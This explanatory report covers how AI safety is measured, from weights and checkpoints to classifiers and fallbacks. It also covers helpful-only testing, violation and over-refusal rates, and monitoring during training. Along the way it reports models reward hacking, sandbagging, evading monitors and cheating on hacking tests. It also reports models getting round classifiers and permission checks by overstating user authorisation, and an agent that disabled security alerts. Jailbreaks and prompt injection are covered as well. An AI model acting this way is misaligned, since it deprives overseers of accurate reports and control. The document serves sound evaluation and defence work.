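# Measuring the safety of an AI model and of the system around it, and setting thresholds that pause training

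## Models, safeguards and checkpoints

Safety testing of an AI model measures what harm the model could do and how often it does it in practice. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before a release and sometimes during training. Government institutes and independent groups run their own. Each result applies only to what the tester ran, which may be the model alone or a finished product with filters on its inputs and outputs. The same model can look dangerous in one test and harmless in the other. A developer that wants to stop training when safety gets worse first has to decide whether it is measuring the model or the product.

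### How developers make a model

A large language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together encode what the model has learned and how it tends to behave. Training adjusts the weights many times in small steps. At each step, the network processes some data, and an algorithm calculates how far the output fell short and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. If a model declines to help with poisons, it does so because these adjustments made declining the likely output, not because an engineer wrote a rule.

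The first stage is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes developers feeding a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the network learns to predict the next fragment of a passage. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a good deal of chemistry and network security, among other subjects, and has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers can add some protection at this stage by removing dangerous documents from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading AI developers, gives two reasons why this protection is limited: the same knowledge is often useful for vaccine research, and a model can piece together a dangerous method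 from harmless sources.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and adjust the weights so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a group of people comparing answers, a second model that predicts which answers those people would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

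Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a model passes tests by tampering with them and the grader misses it, the model will tamper more often. Developers call this reward hacking. It matters more now that much reinforcement learning gives the model tools to run code and open files, sometimes for long stretches, because the model is already acting on a computer during this stage of training.

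A training run also produces more than one model. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints let a run resume after a hardware failure and give testers a fixed version to test while training continues. Each one is a complete model that anyone with the file and enough computing power can run. The latest checkpoint need not be the best in every respect, since training aimed at coding may weaken a refusal that the model learned earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, and they run these tests on checkpoints.

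### One request through a product

The same report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. The system adds a chat interface, web access, content filters and other parts to one or more models. To see what those parts do, suppose someone opens an account with a chat product and asks for a working program to break into a hospital's patient database through a flaw that nobody has patched.

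Before the main model receives anything, an input classifier reads the request. This is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that estimates how likely the text is to break the rules. Above some cut-off the product returns a stock refusal and the main model never runs. The protection at this step lies outside the weights. (The classifier may well have weights of its own, but they are in a different file, and a thief who copied the main model would not have copied the classifier.)

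Suppose the person disguises the request as a homework exercise and the classifier lets it through. The model receives it, along with the developer's standing instructions, and generates an answer. If post-training worked, the answer is a refusal, and the protection comes from the model's weights. The user may see no difference between this refusal and the classifier's. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in the definitions of *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that refusal can come from post-training or from a classifier that returns an uninformative reply in the model's place.

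If the model still complies, an output classifier checks the answer. Some designs check it while the model is still generating it and can stop it partway through. This protection is also outside the model's weights.

The last step is to check the company's conversation logs. Automated searches can find a pattern that no single message showed, such as one person splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces. Staff may then review the account and close it, or in a severe case contact the police. Like the classifiers, this step is outside the model's weights, but it happens after the person has the program, so it can only prevent the next one.

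OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection afterwards. OpenAI also limits who can use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A few protections are hard to assign to either the model or the system around it, such as detectors that read the model's internal activity and weaker models that take over risky requests, but the distinction is clear enough for the steps above to allow some definitions.

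The *model alone* is the trained weights run without any outside classifier, filter or monitor. It keeps the behavior it learned in training, including refusals. An *external safeguard* is any protection outside the weights, including input and output classifiers, filters, monitoring, access limits and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments that restrict what a model can reach). The *full system* is the model together with the external safeguards, instructions and tools used in a particular setting. The same model can be part of several full systems, such as a public chat app and a coding agent used by the developer's own staff.

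The boundary matters because trained refusals travel with the model's weights, while external safeguards such as classifiers stay on the server. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, whoever holds them can run the model without those external safeguards and can remove the trained refusals with further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that post-training has a fairly shallow effect compared with pretraining, and one line of argument that fine-tuning only adds a thin layer over abilities the base model already had. On that view, a model trained to refuse to help attack a hospital still contains the knowledge of how to do it.

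### Capability and propensity

That possibility is the reason to measure capability and propensity separately. *Capability* is what a model can do when it tries and is well prompted. *Propensity* is how often it does something harmful or unauthorised in a given situation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) summarises the distinction as what the system can do versus what it tends to do.

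Testing what a model can do when it "tries" does not require believing that it has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having a capability from displaying it. A failed test shows only that the model did not display the capability. How strongly the failure suggests that the model lacks the capability depends on how thoroughly the tester worked to draw it out.

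The hospital request gives one example of each mismatch. A strong model with thorough refusal training is able to write the break-in program but unwilling to. A small, older model with no refusal training agrees at once but produces code that does not run, so it is willing but unable. The hospital is safe today in both cases, but for different reasons. A cleverly worded prompt might get the strong model to write the program, while the small model would have to be replaced by a better one. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the first model may be fit for release through a restricted interface, but that its developer should not release the weights. In their view, the second may be fit for release as it stands, but its lack of refusals is a warning about whatever more capable model comes next.

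The two quantities also behave differently as they grow. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula of test theory, in which the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, rising from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never lowers it. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

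A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is a hill. Success is likely while the tendency lies between the limits and falls away on both sides, so that too much of it does damage just as too little does. (If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the ordinary capability formula returns.)

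Caution in answering requests seems to fit this picture well. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so developers aim for a band. Most safety tests use a simpler measure, the frequency of a behavior, which means little without a description of the situation. A model may stay in its own folder through a thousand easy tasks but search other people's files when a task is impossible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related criticism of existing tests, that when the situations vary in difficulty, a score can mix up what the model tends to do with what it can do.

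If a model refuses to write the break-in program, a tester measuring its capability doesn't learn whether it could. Developers avoid this problem by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version trained or adjusted to refuse little or nothing. Sometimes they can use a checkpoint from before the refusal training. But developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, as Bowen and colleagues note, in which case no such checkpoint exists and someone has to make the helpful-only version separately.

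The model alone and the helpful-only model both run without external safeguards, but the model alone is the version the developer means to release, with its refusals intact, while the helpful-only model has had them deliberately removed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports standard safety evaluations of the model alone, run "without system-level safeguards" to check its underlying behaviour. In an internal hacking test that OpenAI (2026) described in July, the models had reduced refusals as well as no production classifiers, because the aim was to estimate the most they could do. Results of this second kind are good evidence about capability but poor evidence about how often the released version would misbehave, since the developer has deliberately changed part of that behaviour.

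### Two questions, and a run in progress

Anyone deciding whether to release a model, or to go on training it, needs to know how safe the model is if everything around it fails, and how safe the whole system is as people actually use it. Tests of the model alone help answer the first question, with the helpful-only version showing how bad the worst case could get, and tests of the full system help answer the second. The first question matters because safeguards can fail in ordinary ways, such as when a prompt slips past a classifier, someone steals the model file, or somebody forgets to switch on a filter.

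The first question matters more during training, when developers usually can't rely on the product's classifiers to prevent harm. They built those classifiers to screen users' requests, and a training run has no users. It has an environment that provides tasks, tools for the model to use, and a grader. Trained refusals may not help much either, even if the run has reached the stage that instils them, because the danger is that the model does something unauthorised to get a good score, which can happen without anyone asking for anything harmful. OpenAI treats this risk as separate from misuse by customers, and observes that it applies to internal development as much as to a released product.

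The system around a model in training is the research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company paused some of its training, lists sandboxes for any code the model writes, isolation from the internet, and monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning. Until that summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. For Astra, OpenAI also encrypts the checkpoints and requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally.

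All of these are external safeguards, so a training run has its own full system, and the second question applies there too. But this system is different from the product. Evidence that the chat app blocks requests for break-in programs is irrelevant to whether the sandbox would contain a checkpoint the developer saved last night, and the weights will have changed again by the time anyone finishes testing that checkpoint.

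## Deciding which configuration a safety claim is about

Nobody can test the claim "this model is safe", because it doesn't specify who might cause harm or what safeguards they would face. Before running any tests, a tester has to write down the claim, the threat and the configuration. A *configuration* is the exact combination of weights, instructions, tools and external safeguards under test.

A safety claim might be that fewer than one in a thousand attempts to get a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital database produce working code. If the threat is a member of the public with an ordinary account and a few days to spare, the configuration to test is the public chat app with everything switched on. If the threat is someone who has copied the weights, the same claim requires testing the helpful-only model with no classifiers.

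Evaluators should choose which configuration to test based on the threat, but in practice the choice often depends on what they can access. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that outside evaluators, including government institutes, mostly tested the guarded versions of models, possibly because they couldn't access anything else. Such results can support a claim about the public product, but they reveal little about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

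| Threat | Trained refusals | External safeguards that remain | Configuration to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public misuses the guarded product | Present | Input and output classifiers, log searches, account bans | The full product, with testers trying to get past it |
| A vetted customer, or someone using that customer's account, misuses a version with looser filters | Present, sometimes loosened | Identity checks, logging, whatever filters the developer keeps on | The customer's version, with the same filters off |
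| Someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them | Present until someone trains them away | None | The helpful-only model |
| An agent acts without authority during training | Possibly unfinished, and often irrelevant | Sandbox, network isolation, monitoring of actions | The current checkpoint, with the run's own tools and tasks |
| An agent acts without authority in the developer's internal use | Present, but often irrelevant | Permission checks, monitoring, limits on staff access | The internal version, with its real tools and permissions |

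The entry for stolen weights is "None" because security measures such as encryption and access controls, though developers spend heavily on them, only make theft less likely and do nothing once the file is on someone else's computer.

With an unauthorised agent, the safeguards have to contain the model itself, so the tester also has to find out whether the model can get around them. A test of whether strangers can extract weapons advice would not show this. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in internal use where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

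### One model, several products

A developer with one successful model can face all five threats at once. Anthropic's 2026 releases are the clearest example, because the company sold the same weights under two names. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) presented Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, frontier AI development and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. It lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it to a small number of partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the partners as cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and reported that Anthropic was working with the US government on the deployment.

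The June card reports results for Mythos 5 without safeguards. One test involved turning known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, in a simplified setting without the browser's outer defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, against 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older public model. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing world-class experts in developing novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at those abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, which Fable 5's classifiers do not protect against.

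The card has no cyber capability scores for Fable 5, which Anthropic argues would be redundant. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a full attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. A flagged request normally goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This seems roughly right, but it is an inference. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300, and the card has no score for what the stronger model had achieved by then.

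The September pair repeated the arrangement with a stronger model (98.0% on the Firefox test) and more ways to reach it. Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards for customers in a Life Sciences Verification Program and planned to do the same for cyber. It also used Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all its enterprise customers, so at least three full systems now used the same weights. Fable 5.1 let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic again concluded that the public version gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but that conclusion can't cover a task the classifiers now let through.

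In the September card, "Mythos 5.1" refers to three configurations in different places: the version with more permissive safeguards for vetted users, the model with no safeguards, and the model on the programming interface (API) without a system prompt. A safety claim that is true of one configuration may be false of another.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group, under the name Daybreak Red. Approval covers a particular domain and use, and OpenAI keeps monitoring these customers and restricting the highest-risk help. Based on the quoted wording, OpenAI might be running the same weights with different instructions and filters, or serving a version with less refusal training, which would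 be a different model. In the second case, testing the public version's weights would not test the model that approved customers use.

### Protections that are hard to place

One way to sort protections is by whether they remain when someone copies the weights to another computer. *Trained refusals* do, though a thief can remove them with further training. Bowen and colleagues tested this on Meta's open Llama 3 models. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, the models refused far less and answered multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry about as accurately as before.

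A *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message, does not come with the model. Unlike a classifier, which is a separate barrier, it works only by changing what the model itself does. The effect can be very large. Anthropic ran simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and graded whether the model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of them (give or take 14 points) through the API with no system prompt, and in 96% (give or take 6) in the claude.ai app with its prompt. Mythos 5, without the new classifiers or a system prompt, scored 54%, so the classifiers seem to have contributed little. A company that builds a counselling app on the API and writes no safety instructions gets something close to 58%. It makes sense to test the model without safety instructions and to report the run with them as a separate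 configuration.

*Probes* are harder to classify. As a network processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe is a small detector trained to recognise patterns in them. Anthropic's cyber safeguard uses one to screen all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model. The probe uses data from inside the model, but it is an external safeguard because it doesn't change the model's weights or the answer the model writes. Unlike an ordinary text filter, it depends on the exact weights. When Anthropic opened a public contest to break its safeguards, it ran them on Opus 4.8 and had to train a new probe for that model. It listed the mismatch with Fable 5 among its reasons for caution about the results. A probe fitted to one checkpoint may likewise need refitting for the next.

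With a *fallback*, the user gets an answer from a different model. If a share *f* of requests triggers the switch, the full system's violation rate, meaning the share of test runs in which it does what it should not, is

(1 − f) · v₁ + f · v₂

where v₁ is the stronger model's violation rate on the requests it keeps and v₂ is the weaker model's rate on the requests it receives. At launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. The June card is more careful and describes Fable 5's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

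The second term is easy to forget. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get its models to do short hacking tasks, some of them fairly simple. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards and on 5% with Fable 5. Axios, however, wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic describes the attacker as being blocked and starting again, which matches the API's default behavior. The chat apps instead send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically. The 5% may therefore not apply to the apps, and "Fable 5" refers to at least two configurations.

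*Identity checks* control who can send prompts to a model, not how it responds. Given the same prompt, a version for vetted customers answers an honest security engineer and an impostor in the same way, so its violation rate doesn't measure the benefit of vetting. A developer relying on vetting needs evidence that the checks work, such as how often false applications succeed or how quickly staff notice a stolen account. It also needs to know how the model would respond to an impostor who gets through.

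### What a bare-model score depends on

It is tempting to call the safety of the model alone "intrinsic", as if it were a fixed property like the mass of a brick. But a language model does nothing until it receives an input, and then it produces probabilities for what comes next. Its violation rate is therefore a function of several things:

V(weights, instructions, tools, sampling settings, external safeguards; tasks)

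Testing the model alone means testing it without external safeguards, but doesn't specify the other settings. The system prompt result above shows how much the instructions can matter, and other settings matter too. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Against the same monitor, it succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of 16 possible milestones on its own, and 12.61 when the testing software told it to keep going each time it stopped early.

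Then there is chance. Developers usually have a model pick each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a violation rate of 0.1%, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one violation. A score from one try per prompt fairly describes the risk from a casual user, but it understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

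Although every score depends on the configuration tested, the model is still worth testing without safeguards, because all the products share its weights and a thief would get them. A model that misbehaves across many prompts and tools is worse in a way that matters, even though no single number captures it. But each score should be reported with the checkpoint, instructions, tools, amount of thinking, number of attempts and tasks used to produce it. Even careful tables can mix these conditions. In its June results on harmful requests, Anthropic averaged the Opus and Sonnet models over runs with thinking on and off, while the Fable and Mythos figures came only from runs with thinking on.

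### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should publish both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" results for each model. Pre-mitigation results estimate the harm someone could do after getting past every protection, whether by clever prompting, fine-tuning through a customer interface or stealing the model. Post-mitigation results estimate the harm someone could do with the current protections in place. Both give only a lower limit on the danger, because testers may fail to draw out an ability and cannot try every attack.

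Each set changes how to read the other, as the hospital request showed with one model that was able but unwilling and another that was willing but unable. If a model is both able and willing, the authors want stronger protections before any release.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with four models that are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current models. To measure capability, they used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions are bland enough that models almost never refuse them, so the researchers could estimate what the models knew without having helpful-only versions. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Another automated grader then judged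 the answers. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper, they applied cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary.

| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests | Reading at the 60% and 20% cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger protections before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Fit for a restricted interface if the weights stay secure |
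| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights |

The readings depend heavily on the cut-offs. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about later models. The sample is also small. If each answer is counted as a yes or no, a model that complied with 5 of 39 requests would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% cut-off. Knowing the answers to chemistry questions is also much less than being able to make a weapon.

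A more basic problem here is that "post-mitigation", as the paper defines it, covers both trained refusals and outside filters. The test sent requests to released models and graded the responses, so o1's low compliance could have come from its weights, from a filter in front of them or from both. The difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to release o1 through an interface, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a training run had damaged the model's refusals, because an unchanged filter could hide the damage. Separating the two takes three measurements instead of two: the helpful-only model, the model alone and the full system.

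Bowen and colleagues answer several objections. One is based on the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If a developer can show either that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses, the argument is complete and the other test seems unnecessary. They reply that test results should also inform strategy, including plans for when a protection fails. This seems right for a developer that will train a stronger model within months, but it is a weaker reason to delay a particular release. They accept that making a helpful-only version creates a dangerous file that needs guarding. They also concede that their proposal addresses misuse but not models that act against their developers' wishes, so it leaves out the two agent threats among the five in the table.

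The 2025 paper found that companies rarely tested both versions, with OpenAI's report on o1 as the best exception. The 2026 cards come much closer to covering both. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported biology trials on a helpful-only version, hacking scores with safeguards off, refusal rates for both products, and attempts by outsiders to break the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints for hacking ability and, separately, the launch version of the cyber safeguards, which is close to the government access the paper recommended. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also includes results for the model alone.

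Most of the remaining gaps are about which configuration Anthropic tested. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 came from an earlier point in training than the final model. Anthropic expected the two to match but did not compare them directly. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic ran its general tests of harmful requests with the production classifiers on for Fable 5 in June, but without them in September.

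That makes the headline numbers easy to misread. In the September card, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 score almost the same on claude.ai, giving harmless responses to 99.54% and 99.53% of harmful requests. Fable 5's score in June was 98.51%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to routine changes in the tests. Comparing Fable 5.1 with that earlier score would show an improvement that disappears when the restated score is used. On the API without a system prompt, the rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1.

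## Measuring the model with outside safeguards removed

Anthropic found Fable 5.1's drop in harmless responses only because it also tested the model without the app's standing instructions. To find out what a model learned in training, a developer has to remove everything around the model, then test what it can do, how it responds to harmful requests, and what harm it does without being asked.

Capability tests use the helpful-only model, while behaviour tests use the version the developer plans to release, with its refusals intact and the classifiers off.

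### What the model can do

A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do, so the tester should give it every advantage: the tools a skilled attacker would have, software that lets it take notes and recover from mistakes, plenty of computing time, and many attempts. Leaving any of these out lowers the score without making the model less dangerous. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs many such tests for the British government, found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared and how fast the most advanced ones seemed to be improving.

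AISI's hardest hacking test shows how much the budget for each run can affect the result. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have been failures.

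AISI disabled the models' safeguards for this test and describes the results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent might improve them. But some features of the network made it easier to attack than a real one. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute on a set-up error that started the models further inside the network than intended. The network was also small, with some standard protections switched off and nobody watching for intruders. The results are therefore a minimum only for that network, and a poor estimate of what the models would do against a company with a competent security team.

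The number of attempts matters most for tasks that a model can do only some of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in an earlier AISI exercise, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated corporate break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate were 20%, three attempts would all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the model couldn't do the task. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

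A success rate also needs a human comparison. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. On one task, working out what a compiled program does, the model took 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI estimated that a human expert could spend about 12 hours, as Digital Today reported. A good baseline would have several experts attempt the same tasks with the same tools, and would record their failures as well as their times. One estimate for one task is much weaker evidence, but the gap is about 70 to 1, so the model would still be far faster even if the estimate were badly wrong. This kind of comparison also doesn't show how much a model would help a person attack a network, which AISI did not measure in Zero Energy.

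Weak prompting and small budgets can accidentally make a model's score too low. A model can also lower its score by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, so the result is better evidence of the monitors' limits than of how the model usually behaves.

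It is harder to establish whether a model underperforms deliberately without being instructed to. On OpenAI's high-level biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks the best explanation is that the model detected the tests and held back. That's a reasonable suspicion, but the evaluators used different tasks, and a slight decline could be noise. Evaluators can check by briefly training the model on correct solutions and testing it again. A hidden ability should return after a few examples, much sooner than the model could learn a new one.

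Scores can also be too high, because a model that looks up the answer gets credit for a skill it didn't use. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests and found it in all five models it examined, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), with no clear link to how capable the model was. These are lower bounds, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating remains in its results, but the readers may have failed to recognise some.

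### How the model handles harmful requests

The tester now switches to the release version, keeps the classifiers off and sends three kinds of request. Some are plainly harmful, such as the request for a program to break into a hospital's patient database. Some are adversarial: they ask for the same thing in a form designed to get past the model's refusals (a *jailbreak*). The rest are harmless but resemble harmful requests, such as a hospital administrator's question about how to tell whether the database has the latest security update.

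This gives two rates:

violation rate = harmful requests that received disallowed help ÷ all harmful requests sent

over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refused ÷ all harmless requests sent

A model's violation rate and its helpfulness on legitimate requests should be read together, since a model could bring its violation rate to zero by refusing everything. Anthropic's September card reports 94.67% harmless responses for Fable 5.1, which is a violation rate of 5.33% on that set of requests. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", which is also one minus the violation rate, and plots it against helpfulness on legitimate requests. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, which is much stronger evidence of better judgement than a lower violation rate alone.

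Either rate depends heavily on where the requests come from. OpenAI built its main set from difficult production conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. A model with a 5% violation rate on such a set could have a far lower rate among ordinary users, so the number helps in comparing models but is a very poor predictor of how many harmful answers a product will give.

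Comparing models on a fixed set of jailbreaks can also be unfair. OpenAI built its set by having attacker models write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer of these prompts than Astra does, which OpenAI says it expected because the attacks were developed against earlier models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI never used to generate training data. This helps to show whether Astra learned something general or only learned to recognise familiar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would require attacking each model afresh with the same effort.

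OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closer to this. Its attackers read the model's answers and adjust, and the model passes at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assumed that attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, so measuring the success rate over repeated attempts is more reliable than extrapolating it from single ones.

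Harmful instructions can also reach a model through a web page or document that it reads while doing a legitimate job, which is called *prompt injection*. OpenAI reports that resistance to it rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. This is a big improvement, but a thousand independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of at least one success.

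Some safety scores in OpenAI's card describe the model and its safeguards together. The company ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. It tested the model on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence both with and without "safety context", a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Reporting both results is better practice because readers can see what the score would be if the safeguard failed.

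All of these rates depend on a grader, usually another language model, that decides which answers count as violations. To check it, people label a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the tester works out two numbers: the share *s* of real violations that the grader catches, and the share *c* of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. If the true violation rate is V, the grader will report

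observed rate = V · s + (1 − V) · (1 − c)

Suppose V is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of violations and correctly passes 98% of acceptable answers. That sounds like a good grader, but it will report a rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true one, and about 69% of its flags will be false alarms. The tester can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

V = (observed rate + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

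The correction is only as good as the human labels. When violations are rare, a random sample of 200 answers may contain only two, far too few to estimate *s*. The people labelling should therefore also check extra answers that seem likely to be violations, and adjust the estimate for this oversampling. They should repeat the check for each new model, because a grader that worked well on short refusals may be less accurate on a model that answers half the question and declines the rest.

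### Harm that nobody asked for

Unrequested harm is harder to measure because testers have no list of requests to send. Whether an agent deletes someone's files or uses a password it shouldn't have depends on its task, the obstacles it meets and what it can access. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation and describes the three substitutes it uses.

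**Fixed tests** check for known failures. When OpenAI finds a model misbehaving, it often builds a set of tasks that could bring out the same behaviour, with written grading criteria. Its tests for GPT-6.2 cover, among other things, whether an agent gets around an explicit denial, hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can track a known problem from one model to the next. But a good score doesn't show much about problems nobody has thought of yet.

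**Observation of real work** can catch some of those. OpenAI counts misalignment flags, the warnings its monitors raise, during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors the agents its own staff use. In one case that would have been hard to think of testing in advance, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too.

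Real work is a poor place to compare models. Staff may give a new model harder jobs than the old one, so it gets more flags without being any worse. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. Safeguards also stay on during real work, which makes it harder to measure the model alone. If a safeguard blocks an agent's first wrong step, nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

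OpenAI compares models by replaying a fixed set of production conversations. It removes identifying details, stops each conversation at some point, and has different models continue from the same context. This is simple for chat, but a new model acting as an agent may run a command that the original never ran, so the log contains no result for it. OpenAI has a separate language model simulate the result, based on a snapshot of the code repository and the tool calls and responses in the log. Because every model faces the same jobs, a difference in flags is much more likely to come from the model.

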